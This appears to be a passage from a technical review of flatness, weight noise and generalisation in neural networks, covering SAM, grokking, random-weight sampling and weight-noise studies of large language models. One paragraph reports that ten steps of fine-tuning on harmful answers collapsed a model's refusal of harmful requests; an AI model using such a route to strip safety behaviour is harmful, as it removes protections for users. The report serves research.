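Random-weight perturbation is a natural comparison because it also favours flat solutions, but with random perturbations. Each step adds fresh Gaussian noise to the weights, computes the gradient at the noisy weights and uses it to update the original weights. On average, this minimises the training loss under noise and so favours average flatness. If average flatness were enough to improve accuracy, this method should improve it too. Jacobson and colleagues write that it has shown no consistent benefit in earlier work.

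The researchers' interest was partly practical. Analog chips can run networks with little energy, but they store weights as physical conductances, which are imprecise. A network on such a chip has to work even when its weights are slightly wrong, so the researchers measured test accuracy both with and without noise in the weights.

They describe the noise as a fixed fraction σ of the largest weight in each filter, a group of weights that feeds one output channel of a convolutional layer. (Their formula instead scales the variance in proportion to the largest weight.) If the weights in a filter are roughly normally distributed, the largest is typically three to four times the size of a typical one, so σ = 0.07 means noise about a quarter as large as a typical weight. The test accuracies for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 were:

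| Training method | No test noise | Test noise 0.02 | Test noise 0.03 | Test noise 0.05 | Test noise 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 79.3% | 77.2% | 72.0% | 56.2% | 47.1% |
| Random noise, σ = 0.03 | 79.0% | 77.6% | 75.8% | 68.0% | 52.6% |
| Random noise, σ = 0.05 | 78.7% | 77.7% | 76.3% | 70.4% | 56.6% |
| Random noise, σ = 0.06 | 78.0% | 77.2% | 76.0% | 71.0% | 59.3% |
| Random noise, σ = 0.08 | 77.1% | 76.2% | 75.2% | 71.0% | 61.4% |
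| SAM, ρ = 0.2 | 81.2% | 78.7% | 75.3% | 64.4% | 53.6% |
| SAM, ρ = 0.3 | 80.3% | 79.1% | 76.8% | 66.5% | 52.9% |
| SAM, ρ = 0.8 | 72.3% | 71.0% | 67.0% | 50.9% | 19.0% |

Each figure is an average over three trained networks. Figures with test noise are also averaged over ten draws of noise per network. At the highest noise level, accuracy typically varied by 2 to 4 points between draws, so small differences in that column mean little.

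Training with random noise made the networks more tolerant of random weight changes, as intended. Test noise of 0.05 lowered the SGD network's accuracy by 23 points, but lowered the accuracy of the network trained with noise of 0.06 by only 7. Without test noise, however, every network trained with random noise was slightly less accurate than the SGD network. In this experiment, then, greater tolerance to random weight changes did not come with better accuracy on new data. But noise also makes the training data harder to fit, which could hide a small benefit from flatness.

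Accuracy and robustness to noise also diverged within a single SGD training run. Accuracy without noise kept rising until training converged, while accuracy under noise of 0.05 peaked earlier and then declined.

Jacobson and colleagues prove a PAC-Bayes bound that can favour training with more noise than the network is expected to face in use. Their bound on the loss under test noise is the training loss under the training noise, plus a penalty that shrinks as the training noise grows. In the experiments with random noise, training with somewhat more noise than the test level gave the best result at each test level. The advantage over training at the test level was negligible at a test noise of 0.02 but reached 2 points at 0.07, where accuracy was 61.4 per cent after training with 0.08 and 59.4 per cent after training with 0.07. On Tiny-ImageNet, the network trained with noise of 0.08 had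 the worst noisy training accuracy but generalised best.

SAM works best for small amounts of noise, and random perturbation for large ones. Jacobson and colleagues found that with a large radius, SAM moves quickly to a region where gradients are so small that learning almost stops. They avoided this by starting with no perturbation and increasing it during training, which raised the best radius from 0.3 to 1.0. At a test noise of 0.07, increasing the perturbation gradually improved the best result from 53.6 to 60.2 per cent for SAM and from 61.4 to 65.3 per cent for random perturbation.

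In simulations of two kinds of analog memory, the most accurate method differed between the two. On SONOS flash, which has small errors, the best accuracy was 80.8 per cent for SAM, 79.3 per cent for SGD and 79.0 per cent for random noise. On resistive memory, which has much larger errors, it was 74.3 per cent for random noise, 68.4 per cent for SAM and 65.6 per cent for SGD.

### Blocking flatness during grokking

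The experiments so far try to make networks flatter. In *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, Han and colleagues (2025) instead tried to keep a network from becoming flat. They used grokking, which Power and colleagues described in 2022, where a network memorises the training examples early and generalises only much later. This can happen on small algorithmic tasks, such as adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number.

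Because fitting and generalising happen at different times, an experimenter can look for an effect on generalisation alone. Han and colleagues added a term to the training objective that rewards sharp solutions, which have a high value of the measure called relative flatness. If the network still memorises but generalises only after the term is removed, that suggests flatness is needed for generalisation, which is what they concluded.

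Computing relative flatness at every step is expensive, so they used an upper bound on it for the last layer. Let h be the features that enter this layer, wₖ the weights for class k and pₖ the predicted probability of that class. For one example under cross-entropy, the exact measure and the bound, or proxy, are

κ = ‖h‖² × (Σₖ pₖ‖wₖ‖² − ‖Σₖ pₖwₖ‖²)

B = ‖h‖² × Σₖ‖wₖ‖² × (1 − Σₖ pₖ²)

The bracket in κ is the variance of the class weight vectors when classes are drawn according to their predicted probabilities. Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, points out that adding the same vector to every wₖ leaves this variance unchanged. It also shifts all the class outputs by the same amount, so the predicted probabilities stay the same. But it can make the sum of squared weights in B arbitrarily large.

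Suppose there are two classes, a single feature h = 1, and class weights of 1 and −1. The probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12, and κ and B are both 0.42. Adding 10 to both weights, which makes them 11 and 9, leaves the probabilities and κ unchanged but raises B to 42.

A bound that depends on how we write down the network could still be valid, but it causes problems when training follows its gradient. Training can increase B by making the class weights longer or the predictions less confident. The gradient towards less confident predictions is multiplied by Σₖ‖wₖ‖², so it can be a hundred times as strong in a shifted network. Opazo proves that with three or more classes, adjusting the strength of the regulariser cannot in general correct this, because the two parts of the gradient change the predictions in different directions.

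### Equivalent networks with different updates

Opazo tested this on 45 pairs of networks. The two networks in each pair made the same predictions, but a common shift of the class weights made B a hundred times as large in one of them. Opazo then trained both for one step with the same data, optimiser state and regularisation strength. The pairs were ten transformers for modular addition, ten for modular multiplication, ten fully connected networks for subtraction, ten classifiers on fixed CIFAR-10 features, and five complete CIFAR-10 ResNets.

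After one step, the predictions differed in all 45 pairs. The two subtraction networks in each pair disagreed on 15 to 21 per cent of predictions. The largest difference in a predicted probability was 0.18 to 0.24 for the classifiers on fixed features and at least 0.99 for the complete ResNets.

The proposed repair is to subtract the average class weight vector from every wₖ before computing B, which gives the smallest value of B among all the equivalent versions. With the repaired proxy, paired networks matched almost to the limits of numerical precision. The proxy is still a loose bound, and was over 100 times the exact value in the modular-addition networks.

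The hundredfold shift was chosen to be extreme. In ordinary CIFAR-10 ResNets, B started only 10 to 12 per cent above its centred value, and weight decay reduced the difference further. Setting one class's weights to zero, a standard convention, doubles B on average. But training against the original proxy can make the difference large even if it starts small. Gradient ascent on B multiplies the average class weight vector by 1 + 2ηαs at each step, where α is the regularisation strength and s is ‖h‖²(1 − Σₖ pₖ²). If ηαs is 0.01, the vector doubles every 35 steps. In five CIFAR-10 runs designed to test this, the vector's growth crossed Opazo's threshold for a runaway by the fourth pass through the data.

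In longer CIFAR-10 runs, the original regulariser impaired generalisation. Regularised networks were 10.6 points less accurate on the test data than matched networks without the regulariser (range 7.0 to 16.6). After Opazo removed both the regulariser and some scheduled changes to the optimiser, accuracy rose by 11.9 points on average.

For the causal claim, however, the network should memorise the training data and still generalise late. Opazo required memorisation and a test accuracy at least 10 points below the matched network's, and none of the five runs met both conditions. Three memorised the data but had a smaller gap, and the other two had the gap but had not memorised the data. With the code Han and colleagues released, only one of three runs met both conditions. In the runs that had not memorised the data, poor test accuracy may simply reflect a poor fit.

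The modular-addition results are inconclusive too. No regularised run showed the required delay of 3,000 steps, but three had not generalised when the experiment ended at 100,000 steps, so their delay is unknown. On CIFAR-10, the repaired proxy met both conditions in one of five runs in one variant and two of five in another.

The experiments still show that a penalty on low values of the proxy can reversibly suppress generalisation. They do not establish that flatness is the reason, because the penalty also rewards low confidence and can make the class weights grow without limit, but they do not show that flatness is irrelevant either. An experiment with the exact measure would be a better test, but Opazo's own attempt, which used matched gradients, did not settle whether exact flatness is necessary.

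### Drawing weights at random

All these experiments steer gradient descent. *Loss Landscapes are all you need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) instead removes it and tests whether networks still generalise when the optimiser has no preference for particular solutions. The simplest method of this kind is guess-and-check, which draws random weights until a network fits all the training examples. The probability of finding a given kind of solution is then its share of the volume of all fitting weights, so the method shows what a typical solution is like.

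Some networks fit their training data but generalise badly. In an illustration with 11 training points, Chiang and colleagues used a modified loss to find small networks that fit all 11 but fail on five test points. Ordinary training does not end at such solutions. On very small training sets, the networks they trained without gradients reached test accuracy comparable to that of networks trained with SGD. They concluded that the shape of the loss landscape can explain generalisation without a special bias in gradient descent. In earlier work that supports this conclusion, Huang and colleagues trained a VGG13 with eleven gradient-based methods and two others, and all thirteen resulting networks generalised far better than a linear model.

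The PAC-Bayes bound explains why random guessing can work. Let V be the probability that randomly drawn weights fit the training data. For a random draw from the weights that fit, the KL term in the bound is ln(1/V). Since these weights have zero training error, the bound on their test error is roughly ln(1/V)/n, where n is the number of training examples, ignoring a term for the confidence level. If one setting in 10²⁰ computes exactly the right function, V is at least 10⁻²⁰, so with 1,000 examples the test error is at most about 5 per cent.

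The bound gives no such guarantee for random labels. With two classes, every setting of the weights fits exactly one of the 2ⁿ possible labellings, so the average of V over the labellings is 2⁻ⁿ. The bound on the error rate is then typically at least ln 2, or about 0.69, which is higher than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

The method is limited to tiny problems. A typical labelling of 32 examples with two classes would take about 2³², or 4 billion, draws on average. A structured task can take far fewer, but the number of draws still rises quickly with more examples and classes.

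### Replies to the random-weights result

The volume hypothesis is that random solutions generalise because the good ones occupy most of the volume. Peleg and Hein (2024) disputed it in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*. According to Pakman and colleagues' summary, randomly drawn networks with zero error on up to 32 training examples generalised worse than networks trained by SGD. Peleg and Hein attributed the earlier finding to how Chiang and colleagues had set the starting weights and normalised the loss. More width helped SGD but not random sampling. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that guess-and-check gets worse as certain networks become wider, but the proof does not cover ReLU. It also proves that depth helps in linear networks.

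Yang and colleagues (2026) found support for the hypothesis on larger training sets. They used simulation methods from physics to estimate how much of the low-loss volume has each level of test performance. In many of their models, the most common level was at least as good as that of carefully tuned SGD, although in one case the advantage disappeared when the network was wide enough.

Pakman and colleagues suspected that the size of the training set explained the disagreement. They studied networks whose weights are all 1 or −1 and estimated how many weight settings give each combination of training and test accuracy. Their algorithm moves through weight space by flipping a few signs at a time, with a growing penalty for returning to accuracy combinations it has visited often. Once it visits all combinations about equally often, the accumulated penalties indicate how common each one is.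 The longest run took 645 hours.

For the basic network, which has 75,958 weights, a typical random solution compares with full-batch gradient training as follows:

| Training examples | MNIST, random | MNIST, gradient | FashionMNIST, random | FashionMNIST, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

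The gap shrinks from 30 points to 13.5 on MNIST and from 27 to 9 on FashionMNIST. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser matters most when data are scarce and that the architecture matters more as data increase.

Whether gradient training's advantage shrinks with more data depends on how we measure it. The gap in accuracy has to shrink as both methods approach 100 per cent, but the ratio of their errors does not. On MNIST, the random solution makes 1.7 times as many errors as the trained network with 30 examples, and 2.2 times as many with 600. On FashionMNIST, the ratio falls from 1.7 to 1.4. In the two wider and deeper networks, the ratio also rises on MNIST and falls on FashionMNIST. Gradient training therefore still has a substantial advantage at 600 examples, and we cannot tell from these results whether it disappears with more data.

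Both explanations seem to be partly right. A typical random solution does much better than the 10 per cent expected from guessing among ten classes, so some of the generalisation comes from the architecture. Gradient training improves it further. Batch noise does not explain that improvement here, because full-batch training was more accurate than SGD in 16 of the 18 comparisons.

The volume hypothesis also differs from the claim about flatness, because many separate small regions can have a large total volume. These experiments did not measure how flat the individual solutions were. In a network whose weights can only be 1 or −1, arbitrarily small weight changes are impossible.

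For ordinary continuous weights, Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, prove that random solutions of deep ReLU networks generalise if a much smaller network can explain the data. The argument is that a small network can be built into a large one in many ways that give nearly the same outputs, so its function occupies a large volume. If the small network has width w and depth d and the large one width W and depth D, the error is at most of order

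wdWD/n

apart from logarithmic factors. The width of the large network enters only once, while the number of its weights grows as W², so oversized networks cost relatively little.

With w = 10, d = 3, W = 1,000, D = 10, ten inputs between −1 and 1, weights up to 1 and a tolerance of 0.01, the bound still falls below 1 only with more than about 7 million examples, even if we set its unspecified constant to 1. The network has about 9 million weights. Unlike the flatness theorems for stable minima, this theorem covers deep networks and assumes nothing about how training works.

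Madhow and Wang also allow a share ε of the training labels to be wrong. If the network has to fit the wrong labels too, its error against the true function is of order Wε when there are enough examples and the depth grows with their number. At a width of 1,000, again ignoring constants and logarithms, the guarantee is informative only if fewer than one label in a thousand is wrong.

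## Weight noise in large pretrained language models

Most of the evidence so far comes from small networks, and most of the theory assumes ReLU. Developers first train a large language model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text (pretraining), then adjust it on smaller datasets, for example so that it follows instructions (fine-tuning). Many of these models use smooth activation functions, which don't output exactly zero over any range of pre-activations, so inactive units can only approximately explain why these models tolerate small weight changes.

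During pretraining, a language model processes most of its training text only once and has little chance to memorise it, so its generalisation gap is probably small however sharp the solution is. Studies of language models therefore tend to measure how much of a model's ability remains when its weights change.

### Smooth units below zero

Two common smooth activation functions are

GELU(z) = z Φ(z) and SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z))

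where Φ is again the cumulative normal probability. The table compares them with ReLU for a unit with ten inputs equal to 1 and an outgoing weight of 1. The last three columns give the unit's contribution to the squared length of the output gradient.

| Pre-activation | ReLU slope | GELU slope | SiLU slope | ReLU contribution | GELU contribution | SiLU contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
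| 1 | 1 | 1.083 | 0.928 | 12 | 13.6 | 10.0 |
| −1 | 0 | −0.083 | 0.072 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| −3 | 0 | −0.012 | −0.088 | 0 | 0.0016 | 0.11 |

A GELU unit with a pre-activation of −3 blocks weight noise almost as well as an inactive ReLU unit. At −1, it adds less than 1 per cent of the noise variance that a unit at 1 adds. These contributions can add up when most units are negative. With 95 units at −1 and 5 at 1, the 95 supply about 12 per cent of the total variance. SiLU approaches zero more slowly, so its pre-activation has to be near −6 to block noise as well as GELU does at −3.

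The Llama models use SwiGLU, which multiplies the SiLU of one weighted sum by a second weighted sum. If the second sum is large, it amplifies any noise in the SiLU's output.

The difference between ReLU and GELU matters most for small noise. A ReLU unit with a pre-activation of −1 blocks pre-activation noise of 0.1 almost completely, while a GELU unit passes on about 8 per cent of it. With noise of 1, the ReLU unit switches on in 16 per cent of draws, so it also lets some of the noise through.

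### Replacing smooth activations with ReLU

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2023), in *ReLU Strikes Back*, replaced the smooth functions in two pretrained models of about 7 billion weights each, Falcon (GELU) and Llama (SwiGLU). They then continued training on 30 billion tokens of web text. Accuracy is the average over nine tasks:

| Model | Zero activations before | Zero activations after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
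|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 1% | 94% | 66.8% | 65.2% |
| Llama 7B | 0% | 62% | 68.4% | 67.1% |

(The nine scores listed for the original Llama average 69.9 per cent, not 68.4, so either its loss was larger or one of the scores is a misprint.) The distribution of pre-activations barely changed during the extra training, so the new zeros came mainly from setting pre-activations that were already negative to zero.

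Mirzadeh and colleagues also trained four versions of a model with 1.3 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens, using ReLU, GELU, SiLU and a function between SiLU and ReLU. The four performed very similarly, although ReLU output many more exact zeros, so these zeros evidently aren't necessary for good predictions.

These experiments compared accuracy and the amount of computation, but did not test stability under weight noise. We cannot infer stability from the share of zeros, because a network can become sparser without becoming flatter under Peng and colleagues' equality. A direct test would add the same noise to all four versions of the 1.3-billion-weight model, which differ only in their activation function.

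### Longer pretraining and growing sensitivity

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found that longer pretraining made models more sensitive to weight noise, so better predictors are not always flatter. They trained models with 15 to 90 million weights on 4 to 128 billion tokens of C4 web text, then added Gaussian noise to each weight in proportion to the spread of its starting distribution.

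Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 20 tokens. As the number of training tokens grew, perplexity without noise fell, but the increase caused by a fixed amount of noise rose steadily. Perplexity after noise therefore fell at first and then rose, and the turning point came earlier when the noise was stronger.

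The sensitivity of the loss must have grown along with that of perplexity, because a given rise in loss adds less to a low perplexity than to a high one. The growth is therefore not an artefact of measuring perplexity instead of loss. A more serious concern is that the noise stayed the same while the trained weights may have changed in size, and scale alone can alter sensitivity.

Springer and colleagues explain the trend with a network that multiplies its input by two d × d matrices and has no activation function. The target is also a matrix, made up of features of different strengths, and training learns the strong ones first. Learning a feature of strength s lowers the loss without noise by s². To represent the feature, the squared length of each weight matrix has to grow by s, so noise of variance σ² adds 2dσ²s to the loss. The loss under noise therefore changes by

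s(2dσ² − s)

With d = 100 and σ = 0.05, 2dσ² is 0.5. Learning a feature of strength 1 lowers the noise-free loss by 1, while noise adds back 0.5, so the loss under noise still falls. Learning a feature of strength 0.1 lowers the noise-free loss by only 0.01, while noise adds 0.05, so the loss under noise rises. Late in training only weak features remain to be learned, and each one improves the network's predictions without noise but worsens them under noise.

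Fine-tuning had a similar effect to noise in the small models. At a fixed learning rate, models with more pretraining lost more of their ability to predict C4. Choosing the best learning rate for each model removed the problem on some fine-tuning tasks but not all.

Springer and colleagues also fine-tuned saved versions of OLMo-1B, a public model with about a billion weights, to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. After fine-tuning, it scored up to 3 per cent lower on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and about 2 per cent lower on ARC, a set of science questions.

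The OLMo versions come from a single training run in which the learning rate fell, so they differ in learning rate as well as training length. The small models avoid this problem because the learning rate fell to zero in each of their runs.

OLMo models with 7 billion weights, also trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, showed no such decline. But that is only about 430 tokens per weight, compared with about 3,000 for OLMo-1B and up to 4,300 for a small model with 30 million weights. The larger models may be more robust, or they may not have reached the turning point yet.

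### Basins in benchmark scores

Larger models tolerate more random noise in the experiments of Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*. They moved the weights of instruction-tuned models in random directions and measured four kinds of performance: general knowledge (MMLU), mathematics (GSM8K), coding (HumanEval) and refusal of harmful requests (AdvBench). For Qwen2.5-7B, the coding score changed as follows:

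| Noise per weight | 0 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding score | 88% | 89% | 86% | 80% | 74% | 45% | 0% |

Chen and colleagues use the term "basin" for the region where scores hardly change. The smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 0.5 billion weights, barely had a basin, while the model with 32 billion weights had one nearly twice as wide as the model with 7 billion.

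They then searched for the most harmful direction, using perturbations of the same length as the random ones. All the scores collapsed at the smallest step they plotted. A large difference between the worst and random directions is expected, since the earlier ratio of the worst output change to the typical one, √p, is about 84,000 for 7 billion weights.

The loss and the outputs can still change within a basin in the scores. When Chen and colleagues measured likelihood instead of right and wrong answers, the landscape was smooth, with no flat floor. An answer changes only when noise eliminates its margin, so a larger model could have a wider basin because its answers have larger margins, even if its loss is no flatter. Chen and colleagues argue that the basin is more than a threshold effect, because the model often words its solution differently under noise and still reaches the right answer.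 This shows that the model's ability is robust even though its outputs change.

The size of the basin is uncertain because Chen and colleagues give several different figures. The safety score of Qwen2.5-7B stayed at its maximum only up to noise of 0.001 per weight, but they also claim that more than 90 per cent of directions keep this score unchanged at noise of 0.01. Elsewhere they give the basin's size as 0.003 or 0.03.

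A weight change from fine-tuning can do far more harm than random noise of the same length. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on harmful answers for ten steps, then moved the weights along the resulting direction. Safety collapsed quickly, while the other three abilities they measured held up about as well as they did along random directions.

They also prove that any fine-tuning that moves the weights by a distance D lowers the average score under noise of σ per weight by at most D/(σ√(2π)). At σ = 0.003, this limit reaches 1, the most a score can fall, when D is only 0.0075. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers, moved the weights by 3.14 at one ordinary learning rate, so the limit is too weak to be useful there.

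### Random noise that improves a task

Adding random noise to a model's weights sometimes raises its score. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, added noise of 0.005 per weight to Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights. In larger models, a larger share of the perturbations improved the score on a given task. Most of these perturbations raised scores on some tasks and lowered them on others.

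Gan and Isola turned this into a training method that needs no gradients. It tries thousands of random weight perturbations, keeps the 50 that score best on a small set of examples, and answers each new question by a vote among the 50 perturbed models. The method did about as well as standard reinforcement learning with the same amount of training compute, although Gan and Isola attribute part of the gain to better formatting of answers. They conclude that a large model's weights are surrounded by a dense "thicket" of task experts, meaning nearby weight settings that do better on particular tasks.

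Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains and then removed the weight noise. They gave each voter a fixed random preference for some tokens over others, added to the model's final scores for the next token, and left the weights alone. For OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, the results on a number puzzle and two sets of mathematics problems were:

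| Task | Original model | Weight noise, selection and vote | Token preferences, selection and vote | Ordinary random sampling and vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 66.6% | 91.7% | 90.7% | 92.1% |
| GSM8K | 87.5% | 89.8% | 91.9% | 89.4% |
| MATH-500 | 63.3% | 80.7% | 81.3% | 77.7% |

Most of the gain therefore comes from voting over varied answers, so the method's success is weak evidence about the weights near the trained model. Selecting the best voters mattered more on weaker models. Dufour and colleagues do not rule out the existence of useful experts nearby.

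A related result may explain why such simple changes help. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, fine-tuned 18 language models on 17 tasks. Adding one learned vector per layer, the same for every input, raised mean accuracy from 62.0 to 74.6 per cent, as much as a standard fine-tuning method. If a task needs only a constant change like this, random noise is more likely to supply part of it. This explanation relies on abilities the model already has and does not require a flat loss.

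Flatness has also inspired a change to reinforcement learning. *Sharpness-Guided Group Relative Policy Optimization via Probability Shaping* (Le, Ngo Van and colleagues, 2025) gives less weight to tokens likely to cause large gradients. On logic puzzles, this raised the score of Qwen2.5-3B from 0.42 to 0.63. But the paper measures sharpness by the length of the gradient, and giving tokens less weight shortens the gradient directly. The gain could therefore come from smaller, steadier updates, even if the final model doesn't tolerate more weight noise.

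### What finished models can show

Testing a model with thousands of noise draws measures its stability precisely, but still gives only one data point for comparing stability with accuracy across models. If three models rank in the same order by stability and by accuracy, this is weak evidence that the two are related, because two unrelated rankings of three models would agree one time in six. For six models, the chance is only 1 in 720. But if the six differ in size, as the Qwen2.5 models do, we still cannot tell whether stability matters or whether size improves both. Models from different developers also differ in data, training length and fine-tuning, and there are too few models to adjust for all of these.

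The small models of Springer and colleagues show that a better predictor can be more sensitive to weight noise, but not that it always is. In a model with 127 million weights, Chen and colleagues saw the basin widen during training. The two results may describe different stages of training. Chen and colleagues trained for eight times the usual compute-optimal length, or about 160 tokens per weight, which is near the low end of the range for the 30-million-weight model of Springer and colleagues. The noise and the learning-rate schedules may also have differed.

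Chen and colleagues trained a 127-million-weight version of GPT-2 with and without random-weight perturbation, a method that increases stability by adding noise to the weights during training. With noise of 0.01, the model's loss on web text after 300,000 steps was 2.97, slightly worse than the ordinary model's 2.94. Fine-tuning on Alpaca then raised both losses, but the noise-trained model's rose less, to 3.37 against 3.49. On HellaSwag, however, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text, the noise-trained model did worse after fine-tuning, scoring 37.8 per cent against 39.8.
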